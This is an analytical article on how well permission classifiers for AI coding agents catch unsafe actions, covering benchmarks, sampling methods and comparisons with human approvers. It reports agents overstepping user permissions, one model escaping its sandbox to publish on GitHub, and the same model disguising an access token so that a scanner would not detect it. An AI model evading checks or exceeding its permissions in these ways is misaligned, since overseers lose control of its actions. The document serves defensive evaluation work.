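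Ji and colleagues reasonably caution that the difference between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% reflects the workload and doesn't show a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. Anthropic's cases are accidents from ordinary work, while AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. But the workload accounts for only part of the difference, because the 81% also includes the unchecked edits and depends on how the reference answers define permission. Ji and colleagues also tested only one threat, agents that exceed the user's permission, and not data leaks or prompt injection.

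### The same requests with the rules written out

In November, Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 requests on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They added 244 AgentDojo cases with planted instructions. They logged each call that an agent sent to its checker and used a program to apply the reference answers. Their counts leave out actions that skip the checker, so the study doesn't measure gate coverage.

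On the original requests, Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 unsafe actions (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%). Their false-block rates were 37%, 10% and 31%, respectively. None of the three blocked unsafe actions at a significantly different rate from safe ones. These rates can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged its own agent's actions, and the agents proposed different ones.

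Claude Code's 54% miss rate is also unstable. When the researchers sent the same 24 actions to the same checker model in two later experiments, it missed 10 (42%) and then 16 (67%). The false-block rate depended heavily on the tasks. On the AgentDojo cases, where no agent proposed an unsafe action, Claude Code's checker blocked about 12% of its agent's actions, compared with 37% on the vague requests.

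#### Stronger models and more facts

A more capable checker model did not help. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. They fell from 10 to 1 of 24 for Claude Code, but only because it treats Claude Opus 5.5's refusals as blocks, which also sharply increased false blocks. Counting only misses would make Claude Code's result look like a large improvement.

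More information about the targets did not help the models catch more unsafe actions either. The researchers rebuilt one product's checking procedure to run it with nine different models. With the standard input, the models missed 58% of unsafe actions on average. When they also received the outputs of earlier commands, they missed 62%, and when they also received each target's owner and status, they missed 59%. However, false blocks fell from 25% to 16%.

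#### The missing rules

The explanation lies in the reference answers. Of the 143 unsafe labels, 132 depend on a restriction that appears neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. In the published prompts, some requests ask about "my" stale jobs in a range of tickets, while the widest ones drop "my" and mention only "the stale jobs". The reference answer permits the same jobs in both cases. Knowing that a job belongs to a colleague doesn't make canceling it wrong if nobody has said that colleagues' jobs are off limits.

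Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the missing restrictions as conditions, without listing the permitted files. For one cleanup task, the sentence permitted deleting only files in the test environment that belonged to both a user called Alex and the login component. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, Codex's from 92% to between 20% and 26% in two runs, and Qwen Code's from 80% to 20%. The starting figures come from repeated decisions, so they can differ from the original 54%, 93% and 80%.

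False blocks also fell, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code. The checkers missed fewer unsafe actions and blocked fewer safe ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart. More caution alone would have reduced misses but increased false blocks.

### The figures side by side

In the table, "target list" means AmPermBench's reference answers for what the agent may change. All rows below the leaks use AmPermBench's vague requests.

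| Test | Cases | Source of the labels | Information for the checker | Gate coverage | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, real actions | 52 unsafe, 10,000 ordinary | for the 52, a user's denial or a later flag | user messages, tool calls | not reported | 17% | 0.4% |
| March, leaks | 1,000 synthetic | written as leaks | user messages, tool calls | not reported | 5.7% | – |
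| April, all actions | 142 unsafe, 111 safe | target list, applied by a model | user messages, tool calls; none for edits | 63% | 81% | 20% |
| April, judged actions | 91 unsafe, 69 safe | target list, applied by a model | user messages, tool calls | only judged actions counted | 70% | 32% |
| November, Claude Code | 24 unsafe, 52 safe | target list, applied by a program | user messages, tool calls | not measured | 54% | 37% |
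| Claude Code, repeated | 24 unsafe, 52 safe | target list, applied by a program | user messages, tool calls | not measured | 67% | 42% |
| Claude Code, rules added | 24 unsafe, 52 safe | target list, applied by a program | messages, calls and the rules | not measured | 8% | 2% |
| November, Codex | 84 unsafe, 116 safe | target list, applied by a program | messages, calls, shortened outputs | not measured | 93% | 10% |
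| Codex, rules added | 84 unsafe, 116 safe | target list, applied by a program | messages, calls, outputs and the rules | not measured | 20–26% | 3% |
| November, Qwen Code | 35 unsafe, 49 safe | target list, applied by a program | user messages, tool calls | not measured | 80% | 31% |
| Qwen Code, rules added | 35 unsafe, 49 safe | target list, applied by a program | messages, calls and the rules | not measured | 20% | 2% |

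### Real misses or missing rules?

The high miss rates may arise because the benchmark marks the checkers wrong for breaking rules that nobody gave them. No checker, however capable its model, can recover a rule that is missing from its input. *SudoBench* isolates this problem in a pair of cases where an agent reads a memo asking it to email a client's contact list to a named person. The cases differ only in a header added by the software. The agent should send the list if the header shows that a verified colleague wrote the memo, and refuse if the header names someone at the client company. Without the header, a checker that always gives the same answer to the same input will get exactly one of the two cases wrong.

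*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) reports a similar effect with different rules. The test used 2,643 synthetic tool calls and 23 models that return a probability for each rule without writing any text. Each rule initially had only a one-sentence definition, which left out boundaries that the labellers had used. Adding examples and counterexamples that stated these boundaries raised recall on all 23 models, by 5.5 to 26.1 points, and lowered the false positive rate on 21 of them. One model would have interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions before the change and 4.8% after it.

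Beno works for a company that makes such a checker. The two language models that labeled the cases also wrote the examples. They wrote them without seeing the cases but used the same rulebook that guided the labels, so the examples and labels may agree unusually well. This weakness is greater in the additions by Yang and colleagues, who took them directly from the reference answers. Real users would forget some restrictions and phrase others badly, so the 8% is close to a best case.

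On the other reading, the misses are real because a colleague whose files disappear is harmed whether or not the request mentioned them. I find this persuasive as well, partly because of auto mode's own standard for consent. The checker can block these actions without access to the hidden rule, because the user never named the target, as in the "cancel my job" example. The current default rules also block changes on a shared cluster that reach beyond the resource the user named. By this standard, the checker should have blocked many of the unsafe actions in AmPermBench.

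But the same standard would also block many of the safe actions, because the agent chose their targets in the same way. If a user asks an agent to clean up "my stale jobs" and it picks three, the checker can't determine from the command whether all three are hers. So under auto mode's own rules, many of the misses are real errors, and some of the "false blocks" are correct decisions. This also explains why the checkers blocked safe and unsafe actions at similar rates. Without the rules, they had little basis for distinguishing the two groups, so their level of caution determined how much of both they blocked.

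A checker can block whatever the user hasn't clearly authorized, but it will then interrupt a lot of legitimate work. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) gave models a proposed workplace action and the available evidence, and asked whether to proceed or hold the action for review. Some scenarios came from public incidents, and others reversed the evidence so that the opposite answer was right. Across 30 model setups, 1.0% of unsafe actions were wrongly allowed and 28.1% of authorized ones were wrongly held. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in AmPermBench. The evidence may not be the only cause, since the models and tasks also differ, but the results show that a high miss rate isn't inherent to language model checkers.

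Vague requests are also dangerous in themselves. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), by several of the researchers behind AmPermBench, varied how clearly a request stated its goal and its target. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode crossed at least one boundary in between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs. The agents mostly guessed what the user meant and carried on. The benchmark keeps the same correct answer however vague the request becomes, so some of these violations can be disputed on the same grounds as AmPermBench's labels. Still, a user who writes such a request needs the agent or its checker to stop and ask.

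Missing rules don't account for every miss. Codex's checker rates both how well the user has authorized an action and how risky it is. Even with the rules added, it approved some unsafe actions that it had rated as poorly authorized. It gave 76 of the 84 unsafe actions a low authorization rating, then blocked all 46 of those that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually with a comment that the action was reversible or small. Adding rules also wouldn't have stopped the 51 unsafe file edits in AmPermBench, because no permission checker ran on them.

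I think the miss rates of 54% to 93% mainly measure what happens when nobody has written the rules down, and the rates of 8% to 26% measure how well the checkers apply rules they have been given. Neither is the "true" miss rate. The higher rates are more relevant to an operator whose users write short, vague requests, though none of these studies measures how common such requests are in real use. The lower rates are more relevant to a developer who wants to improve the checker, because the checker could have avoided the errors that remain once the rules are clear.

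### What would lower the miss rate

Writing the rules down helps the agent as well as the checker. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on the three products with the rules added to the requests, no agent proposed an unsafe action, and no task ended with changes outside the permitted targets. With the original requests, 13 tasks had ended with such changes for Claude Code, 54 for Codex and 24 for Qwen Code. The share of tasks that ended in the correct final state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code. These reruns can't measure the checkers' miss rates, because there were no unsafe actions to miss, but they suggest that clear rules can prevent more harm than a better checker would.

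An organization can use Claude Code's settings to list the code repositories, storage and web domains it trusts, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Users can also state limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the checker then blocks matching actions. But the checker rereads these limits from the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long session to save space. A fixed "deny" rule in the settings doesn't have this problem.

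Some decisions need facts as well as rules. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, and the job's owner may appear only in the output of an earlier command. In the rebuilt checking procedure, the models missed 60% of unsafe job cancellations when they had the rules but not the outputs, and 4% when they had both. Over all tasks, the rules alone cut misses from 58% to 9%, and adding the outputs cut them to 2%, although the outputs had not helped without the rules.

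This conflicts with auto mode's design, which withholds outputs from the checker because attackers can plant instructions in them. A safer compromise is for trusted software to look up the specific fact and pass only that to the checker. Claude Code already does this when it checks for unsaved work before a destructive command, and it could look up a job's owner the same way. Nobody has published a test of how many misses such lookups would prevent, or whether attackers could exploit them.

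Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the labelling rule, the checker's input and the restrictions stated in the requests. Evaluations should also report gate coverage, separately for safe and unsafe actions. To measure it, an evaluator has to log every action that changes something, including file edits, and record which ones reached the checker, because a log of the checker's decisions omits the actions that skipped it.

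## Measuring the classifier in use

Once a classifier is running, its false blocks are much easier to find than its misses. Users complain when it blocks a command they wanted, and someone can review every block, but people rarely look at what it allowed. A classifier can therefore seem excellent in its operator's logs while missing more than half of the unsafe actions. To estimate how many it misses, the operator has to check a random sample of the actions it allowed.

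### Why the logs hide misses

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias: whether anyone checks a case depends on the result of the test they are evaluating. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of a cancer scan, where most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy but few of the others do:

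| Scan | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But only one in ten patients with a normal scan had a biopsy, so the five cancers found in that group represent about 50. The corrected recall is 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. The correction also lowers the false positive rate from 42% to 9%.

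This is the same as weighting each biopsy by one divided by the probability that it was done. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) builds on this method. The method assumes that among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were no more likely to have cancer than the rest. The corrected recall is unstable when biopsies find few missed cancers. In the example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise it from 77% to 87%.

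Known misses of a permission checker usually come from users who noticed damage, so the probability of finding each miss is unknown and the correction can't be applied. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to identify failures from users' responses. This method can reveal new kinds of failure, but it can't measure recall, because users don't respond to damage they haven't noticed.

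*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted environment, and ran without review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Checking the seven denials takes only a few minutes, but it provides no information about the other 9,993 actions. The 99.1% approval rate comes from real traffic, while the 90.3% recall for overeager actions comes from synthetic cases, because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous actions. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI can't yet confidently measure false-negative rates on open-ended real traffic.

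The number of blocks does not measure recall. Vorwerck describes the denials in about 10% of Gusto's sessions as evidence that the classifier is doing real work, but a classifier that blocked actions at random could produce the same figure.

### Sampling the actions that passed

Suppose a checker handles one million actions in a month and flags 4,000. Reviewers check all 4,000 and confirm that 700 are unsafe, so precision is 17.5%. They also check a random sample of 3,000 from the 996,000 actions that passed, and find nothing unsafe.

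By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the passed actions could still be unsafe, or about 996 misses. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 700 / (700 + 996), or 41%, to 100%. To show that recall is at least 90%, the operator would have to rule out more than 78 misses, which would take a random sample of about 38,000 passed actions, none of them unsafe.

Real misses are so rare that safe actions wrongly labelled unsafe could easily outnumber them, so someone should recheck every apparent miss. Unsafe actions wrongly labelled safe are harder to catch. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files with a second package that secretly leaks data. A reviewer who saw only the download command would probably label it safe.

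#### Sampling more heavily at high scores

If the checker's scores are informative, many of its misses will have scored just below the threshold, so the operator can use the same 3,000 labels to check 2,000 of the 20,000 highest-scoring passed actions and 1,000 of the other 976,000. Each unsafe action found in the first group counts as 10 misses, and each one found in the second counts as 976. This reweighting keeps the heavier sampling of the first group from biasing the estimate.

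How much this tightens the bound depends on where the misses are. If reviewers again find nothing unsafe, these are the limits at 95% confidence:

| Share of all misses in the high-scoring group | Misses still possible | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59 | 92% |
| 20% | 144 | 83% |
| 2% (scores are no help) | 996 | 41% |
| 0% | 2,928 | 19% |

If at least a fifth of the misses are in the high-scoring group, the same labels raise the lower bound on recall from 41% to 83%. But if the checker gives very low scores to the actions it misses, the new sample is worse than the simple one. Before relying on the tighter bound, an operator needs evidence of how the checker scores the actions it misses, for example from earlier random samples.

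Pinterest has used this kind of sampling for more than a year to estimate how often users see content that violates its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which selects items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. The resulting estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is consistent with reports being an incomplete record of harm.

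Heavier weighting narrows the confidence interval only up to a point. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the risk score made the interval 46% narrower. Weighting by the square of the score narrowed it by about another 15%, but weighting by the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as the plain score did. With such extreme weights, a single low-scoring violation can dominate the estimate. In the example above, six misses in the high-scoring group would give an estimated recall of 92%, and one more miss in the other group would lower it to 40%.

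A more cautious approach is to divide the passed items into groups by score and take a random sample from each. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this on a keyword filter applied to 1.7 million comments. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. With well-chosen groups, they needed as few as half as many labels as with simple random sampling. They recommend making the groups equal in size, labeling a small pilot sample from each, and using most of the remaining labels on the groups with the most mixed pilot results.

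Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine stratified and score-based sampling by sampling more heavily at promising scores within each group. They estimated overall error rates rather than recall. When they used 100 labels to evaluate a model that recognizes handwritten digits, the combination was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. On a small breast cancer dataset, score-based sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, and the combination did better than both. On another dataset, score-based sampling alone did best of the three. Meta, which also samples more heavily where violations are more common, notes that very rare violations still require very large samples.

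### Introducing the classifier in stages

Before the classifier blocks anything, operators can run it in shadow mode, where it scores live traffic and records what it would have done while the existing safeguards stay in place. From these records, operators can estimate how many blocks to expect and draw a sample to label. Reviewers can also see what a flagged action did if it runs, which is no longer possible once the classifier blocks such actions.

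*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes such a rollout for a monitor that looks for errors disguised as plausible text in the output of a system of AI agents. In its first shadow run, the monitor raised a false alarm about star ratings that legitimately repeated across about ten sources. The alarm would have recurred every day, so Wu fixed the rule, and the monitor raised no alerts over the next 26 days. Before looking at these results, Wu had set three conditions for enforcement: no recurring false alarm remained, the monitor had either made a confirmed catch or stayed quiet, and it cost almost nothing on quiet days.

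The monitor raised no alerts in its 12 recorded days of enforcement either. Its precision was therefore zero divided by zero, and Wu reported it as undefined rather than 100%.

A monitor may also be quiet because it is disconnected. While preparing the switch to enforcement, Wu found that the program never loaded the file containing the enforcement setting, so it would have stayed in shadow mode indefinitely. On the first day of enforcement, an audit found that alerts were added to the daily report too late to affect its score.

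Planted test cases can reveal such faults. The operator inserts a known unsafe action into live traffic, makes sure it can't run, and checks whether the classifier receives and blocks it. Wu also disabled the monitor's rules one at a time. In all six tests, the monitor then missed a past error that it normally caught. But the rules caught none of four new kinds of error, so passing tests on known cases is little evidence that the rules will catch new ones.

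Planted cases can also measure whether a classifier has improved. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened auto mode. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. These results measure recall only for the kinds of attack that Apollo planted.

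The next stage is to enforce the classifier's decisions for a small share of users, preferably chosen at random. This limits the damage from a bad classifier and shows fairly quickly how it affects users' work, but it shows much less about rare harm. Suppose one session in 10,000 causes serious damage without the classifier, so the operator would expect five cases in 50,000 sessions. If the classifier prevented half of them, two or three would remain, and a drop from five to two or three could easily be chance.

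OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal release of a model built to work alone for long periods. Users observed failures that the existing tests had not captured, including one where the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to publish results on GitHub. OpenAI paused access, then restored it in limited form after building new tests from these failures and adding a monitor that reviews whole sessions.

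Anthropic made auto mode the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans first and left it optional for Enterprise customers for now. This gave administrators time to prepare, but the two groups can't be compared fairly because customers on different plans do different work.

### Monitoring for drift without labels

Labels are expensive, so operators often watch for drift, which is a change in the classifier's inputs or scores over time. They commonly use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare recent scores with an earlier reference set. The statistic is the largest difference, at any value, between the share of recent scores and the share of reference scores at or below that value. If 90% of the reference scores but only 70% of the recent ones are at or below 0.1, the statistic is at least 20 percentage points.

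In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested shift detection on four safety classifiers and five kinds of change. With the last 100 scores as the recent set, the method detected 86.8% of the changes, on average about 40 inputs after they began. But the changes mostly replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, an unusually large difference. Leong notes that the test measured how well the method detected changes in scores, not losses in accuracy. On mixed production traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless the alarm threshold was reset on representative traffic.

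Comparing two sets of 100 scores would not reveal a small increase in unsafe actions, because chance alone produces a difference of about 19 points in one comparison out of 20. If unsafe actions rise from 0.1% to 1% of traffic and nothing else changes, the true difference is at most 0.9 points.

Score monitoring also can't detect an attack that makes unsafe actions score like safe ones, or a change in the operator's rules, which can make old decisions wrong without affecting any score. On the other hand, a new product feature can shift the scores considerably without changing either error rate. An alarm is a good reason to label a new random sample, but it is still worth labeling one when there has been no alarm.

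### Auto mode compared with human approvers

A permission checker can be an improvement without being perfect, because the alternative is often a person clicking "approve". In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

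The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published figures give the full table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

McNemar's test showed that the gap between 800 and 6 is far too large to be due to chance. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or 5%. Having them review everything auto mode allowed would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

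The testers had no files of their own to lose in this artificial setting, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own projects. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The 89% applies only to clearly dangerous commands. Auto mode did worse on Anthropic's set of real unauthorized actions, where the danger depended on what the user had agreed to.

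The comparison also leaves out false blocks. A tester who refused every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands either side blocked in these sessions. The result still strongly suggests that routine human approval is a weak safeguard. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

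#### Approval fatigue

Anthropic argues that people stop reading permission prompts when they see too many. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, but this is weak evidence of inattention because most commands are safe. If 1% of prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, so they read some requests, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

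The study provides better evidence in another result, which is that the share of dangerous commands testers refused fell from 17% to 5% as sessions went on. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's position in the session was random. If it wasn't, some of the decline could reflect differences between testers with short and long sessions.

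Many users avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Without a permission checker, these users would often have no review.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. The agent took an action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions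 with manual approval, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

Anthropic concludes that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions. The figures are consistent with that, but they don't establish it, because they are shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions. Here is an invented example in which both modes are equally harmful:

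| | All sessions | Flagged | Seriously harmful | Harmful share of flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 100,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 6.3% |
| Auto mode | 100,000 | 2,625 | 63 | 2.4% |

The only difference is that more of the harmless auto mode sessions were flagged. This could happen if auto mode sessions contain more actions, since each action is another chance to trigger a flag. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, in which case the comparison would understate auto mode's advantage. Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing the total number of sessions and the share flagged in each mode, along with a check of some unflagged sessions.

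Users also chose their own mode. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each command by hand. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Sessions with manual approval may therefore include more actions that could cause damage at level 7, even if the reviewers are careful.

The model's grading errors matter less if they occur at the same rates in both groups, because they then can't create a difference where none exists, and false alarms would make the ratio between the groups look smaller than it is. For example, if the grader wrongly marked 2% of harmless sessions as harmful and caught 90% of the harmful ones, the true shares would be about 4.9% and 0.5%. But if the grader could identify the mode, it might judge the two groups differently. Anthropic also doesn't give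 the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

*RAW* (2026) makes a more careful comparison, using conversation logs to estimate how refusals affect whether users continue. It compares conversations with similar content and risk scores, accounts for the date, and clusters standard errors by user because the same people appear repeatedly. For auto mode, this would mean comparing sessions with similar tasks and similar access to production systems. Even then, users may choose a mode for reasons that the logs don't record. Assigning the default mode at random to some new accounts would avoid most of this problem, provided the analysis kept users who later switched in their original group.

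### How blocking changes later actions

When a classifier blocks an action, it also changes the rest of the session. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that after a denial, Codex's main agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, four of the seven denials led to a safer alternative and three to a question for the user. In OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

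Some agents try to get around a block. OpenAI's long-running model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem, but a scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. It stated in its reasoning that it did this to avoid the scanner.

These two kinds of agent can look the same in a recording made without blocking, but they have opposite effects on the checker's results in use. Suppose a shadow-mode log contains one attempt to delete a database, which the checker flagged. If the checker had blocked that attempt, a persistent agent might have tried four more ways to delete the database. If the checker catches 90% of such attempts and its misses are independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the four gets through. An agent that gives up after the first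 block would make the checker look better in use than in the recording, because any later unsafe actions would never happen.

Rerunning the agent with the classifier switched on is more informative than scoring old recordings. OpenAI did this with a small set of environments in which its model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But a rerun doesn't always produce the same behavior, because the model's output is partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. An agent may therefore behave well in one rerun by chance, so each case needs several reruns, with and without the safeguards.

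In live use, the operator can randomly assign sessions to enforcement or shadow mode, keeping all other safeguards the same. Reviewers then label a random sample of whole sessions from each group and compare how many caused harm and how many completed the user's task. This directly measures the effect of blocking, including the agent's retries, so nobody has to guess what the agent would have done next.
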